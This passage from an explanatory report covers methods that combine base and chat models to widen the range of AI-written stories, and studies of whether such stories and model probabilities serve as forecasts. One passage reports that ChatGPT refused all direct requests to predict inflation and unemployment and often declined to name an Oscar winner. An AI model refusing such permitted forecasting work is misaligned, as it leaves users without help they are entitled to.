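With both a chat model and its base model to hand, a user can combine their predictions. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, call their version conformative decoding. The chat model first makes a shortlist of tokens using top-p. Each token *x* on the list then gets a new score:

$$\text{score}(x) = \gamma \log p_{\text{chat}}(x) + (1-\gamma) \log p_{\text{base}}(x)$$

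A softmax turns the scores back into probabilities. The number γ sets the balance between the two models, and the paper uses 0.5, which weights them equally. In the formula, a lower γ gives the base model more influence, but the paper's text describes the opposite, so anyone who uses the method should check which way their software works.

In the example of the three endings, mixing could do better than temperature because it moves the shares back towards the base model's instead of towards equality. If the mixing worked on whole stories with no shortlist, a γ of 0.5 would halve the effect of the reward and leave the base model's shares otherwise intact, giving 7% catastrophe, 33% muddling through and 60% hopeful. A γ of 0.25 would give 14%, 41% and 45%, and a γ of zero would restore the base model's shares exactly.

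The chat model's shortlist limits how much the base model can widen the range of endings. If one token decides the ending, the hopeful and muddling options together hold 99% of the chat model's probability, so a top-p of 0.95 removes catastrophe before the base model's probabilities are mixed in. Peeperkorn and colleagues tried mixing before making the shortlist, which gave more diverse but often poor text. Their main method, which makes the shortlist first, can make an uncommon option more common but can't restore one that has almost no probability in the chat model.

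Peeperkorn and colleagues tested conformative decoding on 53 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, the same forum that D K and Hatzel used. They gave the models the first 20 tokens of a human story each time, because the base models would not reliably write stories otherwise. They used five small model families and generated 50 stories per prompt. Conformative decoding increased variety within prompts for four of the families and kept quality about the same. It did not do so for Llama 3.1 8B, which had lost the least variety in tuning and so had the least to regain. They call the gains modest.

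The finding that DPO reduces variety the most comes from two older OLMo models. SFT also reduced variety in both, and the reinforcement learning that followed DPO in the newer of the two had little further effect. In Olmo 3's stories, SFT caused most of the loss, so a remedy aimed at one training stage may work for one model but not for another.

They also found that the chat models wrote more varied stories when continuing plain text than when given the same request inside the chat template, which suggests a simpler remedy. Anyone who runs an open chat model can leave out the template and give the model the top of a newspaper page, as they would with a base model. Most commercial services add the template automatically, so their users can't leave it out.

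### Handing single words to the base model

BACo, short for Base-Aligned Model Collaboration, switches between the two models instead of blending them. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) first drew ten answers from each model to each of a set of open-ended requests. The base version of Llama 3 8B averaged 8.13 distinct answers, and the chat version 2.58. But a model trained to judge quality gave the base model's answers an average score of 1.28 and the chat model's 7.62.

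Under the basic rule, the base model writes the next word if its most likely token has a probability below a threshold, because many continuations are then plausible. Otherwise the chat model writes it. The best version adds a rule that the chat model writes punctuation and formatting. The program switches models only between words, so that each word comes from a single model.

In the example of the three endings, the base model's most likely option has a probability of 45%. With a threshold of 0.5, the base model would choose the ending, and the probability of catastrophe would return to 25%. With a threshold of 0.4, the chat model would choose, and the probability would stay at about 1%. The threshold therefore affects how often each ending appears, but so does the text the chat model has already written. If that text includes a page of praise for a wise new regulator, the base model will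 probably give catastrophe a low probability too.

Wang and colleagues report that BACo improved diversity and quality jointly by 21.3% over the strongest other methods that need no extra training. They also compared it with min-p and top-p on Llama 3.1 70B, at settings where BACo and min-p had equal quality. Most of BACo's answers were still fairly alike, but about 15% counted as really different, against 8% for min-p and 5% for top-p.

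Four expert annotators compared BACo with the chat model alone. They judged BACo more creative 79.6% of the time on prompts designed to test variety and 61.8% of the time on requests from real users. They also rated its quality higher, although the automatic quality scores were almost the same. In longer stories, BACo's turning points and emotional course varied more at similar quality. For scenarios, this kind of variety matters more than varied wording.

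The choice of which words to hand over mattered. When a program switched between the models at random, the wording varied a lot but the meaning much less. Switching between two chat models added barely any variety, so the variety seems to come from the base model.

The base model wrote most of its words near the beginning of a text. Wang and colleagues think this suits fiction, where early choices such as characters can vary but later ones have to fit them. It could be a drawback for AI futures, because the base model might introduce an unusual crisis that the chat model then resolves in the usual way. A user could try raising the threshold towards the end. Wang and colleagues suggest something similar for other tasks.

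BACo also tends to end texts too early when the threshold strongly favours the base model. These texts are easy to spot by their length, and the program can generate replacements. But if dark stories broke off more often, discarding the short texts would make the remaining set more hopeful, so it's worth reading a few first.

### Training the switch into one model

Running two models takes more memory and time than running one. In *CREATIVEINSTRUCT*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) use BACo only to produce training examples. They took 4,000 writing requests from Tülu 3's tuning data and generated three answers to each, with special markers showing where the base model's words begin and end. They then trained the chat model on these 12,000 answers, so that it learned to insert the markers itself and write more freely between them.

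The table compares three versions of each model on stories. The Vendi score again estimates the number of distinct stories, and another model rated relevance to the prompt from 1 to 5. Each cell gives the scores for the chat model, BACo and CreativeInstruct, in that order.

| Model | Vendi score | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.9 / 3.5 / 4.7 | 3.99 / 3.41 / 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.7 / 3.2 / 4.2 | 4.26 / 3.82 / 3.84 |
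| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.4 / 2.6 / 3.4 | 4.91 / 4.69 / 4.31 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.3 / 3.0 / 3.9 | 3.36 / 3.68 / 3.02 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.5 / – / 3.3 | 4.76 / – / 4.01 |

CreativeInstruct always had a higher Vendi score and lower relevance than the plain chat model, so some of the added variety may come from stories that stray from the request. A separate measure of writing quality rose for four of the five models and fell for the largest, Qwen3 32B.

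The table also gives independent results for BACo, and they are mixed. BACo had a higher Vendi score than the plain chat model for three models and a lower one for Qwen3 8B. It did slightly better than the chat model on a measure of plot structure for two models and worse for the other two. Wang and colleagues compared the methods across many thresholds, while Sahu and colleagues give one result per model, so these figures may not show BACo at its best. Still, they are a reason to test BACo on a given model before relying on it.

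Three annotators compared sets of five-sentence stories from Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training. They found the CreativeInstruct stories more creative in 70.3% of comparisons and more diverse in 57.4%, but only the creativity result was statistically significant. The annotators agreed so little about quality that Sahu and colleagues left those judgments out.

Qwen3 32B has no public base model, so its training examples came from the older Qwen2.5 32B. The training still raised Qwen3's Vendi score, which is encouraging for anyone using recent chat models released without a base version.

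*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes another method that produces a single model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and tuning changes all of them. The researchers replaced some of the chat model's layers with the base model's versions. In three model families, this made answers to questions with many right answers more varied and kept them mostly correct. The results depended on which layers were replaced, and the method also worked in combination with verbalized sampling. It hasn't been tested in the same way on long stories.

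### What each method needs

The methods most people can try depend on their access to the model. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, can run or change the model.

| Method | What the user needs |
|---|---|
| Several answers at once, verbalized sampling, varied prompts | Any chat model |
| Higher temperature or top-p | A service that offers the setting, or the weights |
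| Min-p | A service that offers it, or the weights |
| Leaving out the chat template | The chat model's weights, or a service that accepts plain text |
| Conformative decoding | In practice, the weights of both models |
| BACo | In practice, the weights of both models |
| CreativeInstruct | The chat model's weights, plus a base and chat pair to make the examples |
| Restoring layers | The weights of both models |

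Someone who uses only Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini is therefore mostly limited to prompts. The methods that use a base model suit open families such as Olmo, Llama and Gemma.

Nobody appears to have shown that any of these methods restores the AI futures that tuning made rare. The tests measure how different the answers are, and a set of scenarios can become much more varied without any new catastrophes. Suppose a tuned model writes one hopeful story 82% of the time, and a remedy splits that 82% evenly among ten unrelated hopeful stories. The Vendi score would rise from 1.7 to about 11, but the share of stories that end in catastrophe would still be one in eighty. A useful test would have to compare the endings with those the base model writes.

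## Whether a wider range makes better foresight

Whether a wider range of AI futures gives better foresight depends on how a planner uses it. Scenarios should cover what could happen, so that an organisation isn't caught without a plan, while a forecast should put the right probability on each possibility. The same set of stories can serve one of these purposes well and the other badly.

### Coverage and calibration

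In this invented example, 100 ports install the same autopilot. Before they switch it on, two planners each collect twenty stories about what it might do to a port. The table shows their stories and what happens at the ports over the next five years.

| Outcome | Ports | Stories in the varied set | Stories in the narrow set |
|---|---|---|---|
| No serious trouble | 80 | 5 | 17 |
| Long outage | 15 | 5 | 3 |
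| Strike, and human pilots return | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Ship lost | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The varied set covers all four outcomes. A port that prepared only for the narrow set would have no plan for a strike or a lost ship.

Now suppose the planners treat the share of stories as a forecast. The varied set gives each outcome 25%, while the narrow set gives 85% to no trouble and 15% to an outage. A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score,

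$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k}(p_k - o_{ik})^2$$

where *p<sub>k</sub>* is the forecast probability of outcome *k*, and *o<sub>ik</sub>* is 1 if port *i* had that outcome and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. The varied set scores 0.75 and the narrow set 0.34. Somebody who knew the true shares in advance would score 0.336, so the narrow set is nearly perfect as a forecast, even though it rules out two things that happened. Those two outcomes affected only five ports, so leaving them out costs little. A logarithmic score would be much harsher, because it gives an infinite penalty for calling something impossible when it then happens.

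Calibration is one part of a good forecast. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Xu et al. (2026) point out in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that calibration applies only to forecasts in aggregate. What happens in 2041 therefore can't show by itself whether a 70% chance of disaster that year was right.

### What extra futures are good for

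A planner can't prepare for a future that nobody has thought of. This is the main reason to want a base model's range, and it holds even if the range is a poor forecast. A port's planners can read a story about a lost ship, check whether they have a tug on call, and use shipping records to estimate the chance of an accident.

Variety does not guarantee coverage. Twenty stories about sea monsters, cults and a harbour that wakes up would be very varied and still leave out the strike. Each scenario also takes time to think through, and an organisation that prepares for twenty may prepare badly for all of them. So someone who knows a fair amount about ports has to sort the stories.

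An odd draft can also prompt good ideas even if it is wrong. In *Alternate Histories and GPT-3*, Arbesman gave the model short premises and had it write the history that followed. In one, Jimmy Carter wins re-election in 1980. The United States and Iran restore normal relations, and Carter's government brokers a peace in Afghanistan. The mujahedeen then form the Taliban, whom the United States overthrows in 2001. A slightly different prompt produced a history mostly about gun control, environmental protection and taxes. In one version of a history where aliens invade the Confederacy in 1862, a Rebel Alliance ends up overthrowing a Galactic Empire.

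Arbesman values these histories because they bring out connections that people may not have explored, and suggests using them for brainstorming. In the Carter history, for example, relations with Iran and the Afghan war both go differently, yet American forces still remove the Taliban in the same year as in reality. A reader who finds that implausible can usefully ask what should have changed instead. Jessica Taylor's commentary on Claude's prophecies is useful in a similar way, because criticising a strange entry can lead to a better idea than the entry itself.

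Arbesman also warns that the model behind the stories may be a warped picture of the world. A reader of the post suggested, more simply, that the histories feel right because GPT-3 is good at imitating how people describe history. That would make the stories convincing whether or not the connections in them are real. Arbesman also doesn't distinguish between GPT-3's base and tuned versions, so the post supports using odd drafts more than using base models in particular.

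### What the share of dark endings measures

The case against base models is mostly about reading their output as a forecast. How often a future appears in samples reflects how often people publish it, as in the earlier example of the ten pessimists who wrote most of the pages. The counts probably carry some information about risk, because people tend to write about dangers they take seriously, but it's hard to say how much.

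Language models are poor at judging frequencies, even where good statistics exist. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models know how common things are in the real world. It compared base and tuned versions in six model families, and all of them did badly. In every family, the tuned version did as well as the base version or better. If a base model's wider range came with a better sense of real frequencies, one would expect the base versions to do better on a test like this.

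Dark endings also sell stories, which may skew a base model towards them. That skew may suit a planner who wants to hear more about trouble than about quiet years, and a chat model that leans towards pleasant endings only replaces one distortion with another. But fiction also distorts which disasters appear. A machine that turns on its makers in one night suits a thriller much better than a maintenance contract that gets slightly worse every year, so a planner who collects a hundred disasters from a base model may have plenty of sudden revolts and hardly any slow declines.

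The last objection is that some of the variety lost in tuning was error, as it was for some of Olmo 3's tasks. A reader can discard stories about 2041 that contradict themselves or break the laws of physics, but among the rest it is hard to tell an error from a surprise. Hubinger and colleagues also suspect that models write about future dates as people today would when pretending. If so, even a very wide set of stories could miss possibilities for 2041 that people don't now imagine.

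### Asking ChatGPT for stories about 2022

*Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?* (Pham and Cunningham, 2024) tested directly whether stories make good forecasts. In the spring of 2023, the researchers asked ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, whose training data officially ended in September 2021, about events of 2022 in two ways. The direct prompt listed the nominees for an Academy Award and asked who was most likely to win. The story prompt asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony on television as the presenter reads out the same nominees and announces the winner. Two research assistants ran each prompt 50 times.

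The "base" in the title is misleading because it means ChatGPT as OpenAI supplied it, without further training, and ChatGPT is a chat model. Other forecasting papers use the word in much the same way. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), "Base" means Phi-4 or DeepSeek-R1 14B before the researchers' own fine-tuning, but both had already been tuned. Anyone searching for evidence on base models as forecasters will often run into this usage.

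The table shows how often each prompt produced the real winner.

| Award (winner) | ChatGPT-3.5, direct | ChatGPT-3.5, story | ChatGPT-4, direct | ChatGPT-4, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting Actor (Troy Kotsur) | 1% | 2% | 25% | 100% |
| Actor (Will Smith) | 17% | 80% | 19% | 97% |
| Supporting Actress (Ariana DeBose) | 34% | 73% | 35% | 99% |
| Actress (Jessica Chastain) | 0% | 0% | 13% | 42% |
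| Picture (*CODA*) | 0% | 0% | 2% | 18% |

The differences are large, but some of them come from refusals. Asked directly about Best Actor, ChatGPT-4 made no prediction in 48% of trials and named several people in another 26%. Of the 26 answers that named one person, 19 (73%) named Smith. So the model already usually chose Smith when it named one person, and the story mostly made it name one person more often. For Best Actress, the story still improved accuracy after allowing for refusals, from about 22% of the direct answers that named one person to 42% of all stories.

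A hundred trials about one ceremony also show how consistently the model picks a name, but they don't count as a hundred separate forecasts. The test of foresight has only five questions. ChatGPT-4's most common story answer was right for four of them, which is impressive but limited evidence. Anyone who read the shares as probabilities would have been certain that Kotsur would win, which seems far too confident for a forecast based on data that ended six months before the ceremony.

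The order of nominees in the Kotsur prompt may have helped. The other lists are alphabetical, but this one puts Kotsur, who won, ahead of Ciarán Hinds. The order can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT-3.5 was given the same list and named J. K. Simmons the winner in 83% of its stories.

The results for the economy were weaker. Both models refused every direct request to predict inflation and unemployment. Pham and Cunningham then asked for a scene in which Jerome Powell, chair of the US Federal Reserve, gives a speech in October 2022 and reads out the figures for each of the past twelve months. ChatGPT-4's unemployment figures were close together and included the true rate every month. Its inflation figures varied widely, from 2.5% to 6.25% for October 2021 alone, and were closer to consumers' expectations than to actual inflation. Stories with an unnamed economics professor in place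 of Powell were less accurate. The Powell stories also became less accurate when the prompt added that Russia had invaded Ukraine, although better information should improve a forecast.

### Whether ChatGPT already knew

The models' training data may have included the results. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives September 2021 as the cutoff for the vast majority of the pretraining data, but a footnote adds that both pretraining and tuning used a small amount of newer material. A comment on the blog post *are language models good at making predictions* mentions anecdotes of an early GPT-4 version occasionally producing information about later world events, presumably from its tuning. Will Smith's win would be a likely candidate for such a leak, since he hit the presenter Chris Rock on stage that night and the incident was widely discussed.

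Pham and Cunningham checked for this in two ways. First, they asked about things nobody could have predicted from 2021 data, such as winning lottery numbers and the last four teams in a college basketball tournament, and the models failed every time. Second, they repeated the experiment in May 2024, when ChatGPT-4's training data ran to December 2023. Its stories named Chastain and *CODA* in every trial, up from 42% and 18% of trials a year earlier. Pham and Cunningham conclude that the 2023 answers were real predictions.

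For those two awards, that seems right. It's less convincing for the three acting awards where the 2023 stories were already correct at least 97% of the time, because we would expect the same accuracy if the winners were in the training data. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the result was missing from the training data either. In May 2024, with the result in its training data, ChatGPT-4 named *CODA* in only 2% of direct trials. A little stray text in the training data is also much more likely to include the winner of Best Actor than a lottery number.

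### Calibration before and after tuning

The evidence that does favour base models comes from questions with known answers. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and compared the probabilities the model gave to options with how often options given those probabilities were right. The two matched closely before tuning and much less closely afterwards. According to OpenAI, tuning had little effect on how many exam questions the model got right, so it mainly made the model's probabilities less accurate.

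Newer models show the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, ran MMLU on base and tuned versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They measured expected calibration error,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

To compute it, they sorted the predictions into ten groups by confidence. In each group they compared the average confidence with the share of predictions that were correct, then averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Here *B<sub>m</sub>* is one of the groups, |*B<sub>m</sub>*| is its size and *N* is the total number of predictions. The table gives averages over the six models.

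| Version | Questions right | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 68% | 6 points |
| Tuned, without the chat template | 72% | 19 points |
| Tuned, with the chat template | 73% | 22 points |

These figures come from the models' internal probabilities. When the researchers instead asked the models to state a percentage, the average error was 39 points for the base models and 61 for the tuned models in a chat. A user who asks either kind of model "how likely is this?" therefore gets a much less accurate number than its internal probabilities would give.

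Tuned models' overconfidence depends partly on who seems to be speaking. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were up to 26% more confident in an answer when it was shown as their own than when the same answer was shown as the user's. Somebody who wants a chat model's opinion of a scenario it has just written could try pasting the scenario into a new conversation as their own text. This is easy to do, though nobody seems to have tested it on scenarios.

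Studies disagree about whether tuning harms calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that tuned Qwen3 models were better calibrated than their base versions, at every size and with three ways of measuring confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the opposite for two Qwen3 models on MMLU. The choice of questions and the way of measuring confidence may explain the conflict, which is a reason not to assume that tuning always harms calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that training damages calibration largely because developers don't measure it. If so, they could also fix the damage.

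A base model can also help repair a chat model's calibration. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used the confidence of Gemma 3 12B's base version to adjust GPT-4o's confidence, and GPT-4o's calibration error fell from 21.2% to 7.0%.

### Counting answers instead of reading probabilities

People who generate a hundred stories and count the endings use a different kind of confidence, the share of samples that agree. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested this measure on trivia and mathematics in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same. They checked whether the share of the most common answer matched its chance of being right.

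Base models that answered straight away were well calibrated. If 70% of a model's samples agreed, the shared answer was right about 70% of the time, whether the model was small or large. Many tuned models were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the model stayed fairly well calibrated after SFT but not after DPO.

This is about as close as the research comes to supporting the habit of counting samples. If a model gave 70% of its probability to answers that were right only 60% of the time, it could lower its training loss by shifting some probability away from them. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining already makes such easy improvements. But the loss measures how well the model predicts text, whether or not the text is true. This hardly matters on a trivia question, because most texts that name the capital of France name the right city. Nakkiran and colleagues say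 they would expect the model's probabilities not to match how often its answers are right on questions about common misconceptions.

A base model can be perfectly calibrated about how stories about 2041 end without being calibrated about 2041 itself. If 60% of the novels that begin a certain way end in disaster, the model will end 60% of its continuations in disaster, whatever the real chance of disaster is.

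Long stories pose a further problem, because the explanation requires the model to predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed. Base models often couldn't do this when they reasoned through mathematics problems step by step, and how often they gave an answer no longer matched how often it was right. Their most common answer to school mathematics problems was almost always right, even when far fewer of the samples agreed on it. The ending of a novel presumably depends on even more steps than the answer to a mathematics problem.

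### Tests on real forecasts

Questions about capitals and sums already have answers, so a test of foresight needs questions about events after the training data ends. *FOReCAst* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) uses resolved questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. The models tested include base and tuned versions of two small models. These are the results for yes-or-no questions.

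| Model | Questions | Right |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B, base | 188 | 21% |
| OLMo 7B, tuned | 188 | 65% |
| OLMo 2 7B, base | 145 | 51% |
| OLMo 2 7B, tuned | 145 | 59% |

The tuned versions did better, but not much can be concluded from this. A score of 21% on yes-or-no questions is far below chance, which suggests trouble with the answer format or a strong lean towards one answer. GPT-2 XL, a weak model from 2019, got 67% on a different, larger set of questions. Yuan and colleagues also report better confidence scores for the tuned versions, but they compared the models' confidence with a score based on the Metaculus crowd's forecasts, which doesn't directly show whether that confidence matched events. They also say that the gains may not be statistically robust.

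Later studies have given stronger models harder tests, but have usually left out base models. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) covers models including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3. When the models answered without looking anything up, the best model tested scored 55.0 on an index where answering 50% to every question scores 50. If models this strong gain so little from memory alone, a base model that writes about AI's future from memory is unlikely to forecast it well, however varied its stories are.

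People who want probabilities can do better by training a model on outcomes. Xu et al. describe reinforcement learning that rewards a model based on its Brier score on events that have since been decided. *Future-as-Label* (2026) reports that a model trained on real outcomes beat its starting model, including on 293 Metaculus questions. This training is also a form of tuning, so tuning doesn't necessarily spoil forecasts. Its effect depends on whether the reward comes from raters' preferences or from events. But training on outcomes requires questions that are answered soon, and it's an open question whether skill on those questions carries over to forecasts about 2041.

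### If 60 of 100 samples end in disaster

Suppose someone gives a base model the top of a report dated 2041, draws 100 complete continuations and finds that 60 end in disaster. If they drew the samples independently and kept them all, the model's long-run rate of disaster endings for that prompt and those settings is probably between 50% and 70%. This rate describes the model and the prompt, and changing the report's masthead could halve it.

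Getting from there to the world takes a number that nobody has. Let *k* be how much more readily people write about a disaster than about a calm future they think equally likely. If the model copies their writing faithfully, then

$$\frac{\text{disasters in samples}}{\text{calm futures in samples}} = k \times \frac{\text{writers' probability of disaster}}{\text{writers' probability of calm}}$$

The left side is 60/40, or 1.5. The writers think disaster has a 60% chance if *k* is 1, a 33% chance if *k* is 3, and a 13% chance if *k* is 10. Even with the right *k*, the result would be the writers' belief when the training text was collected, and they could be wrong.

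Comparisons between prompts are a bit more useful. If adding one sentence about a working manual override cuts the number of disasters from 60 to 30, the model has learned to associate overrides with safety, at least in this kind of document. That association may be a cliché of the genre or something engineers know well, and somebody would have to ask an engineer to find out which.

The 60 stories are worth sorting by cause. If a failed override causes the trouble in 25 of them, the port should test its override, but it needn't believe that the chance of failure is 25%. The same caution applies to futures that never appear. If none of the 100 stories mentions a strike, the model probably writes about one less than 3% of the time from that prompt, but this has no bearing on whether the port's pilots are about to strike.
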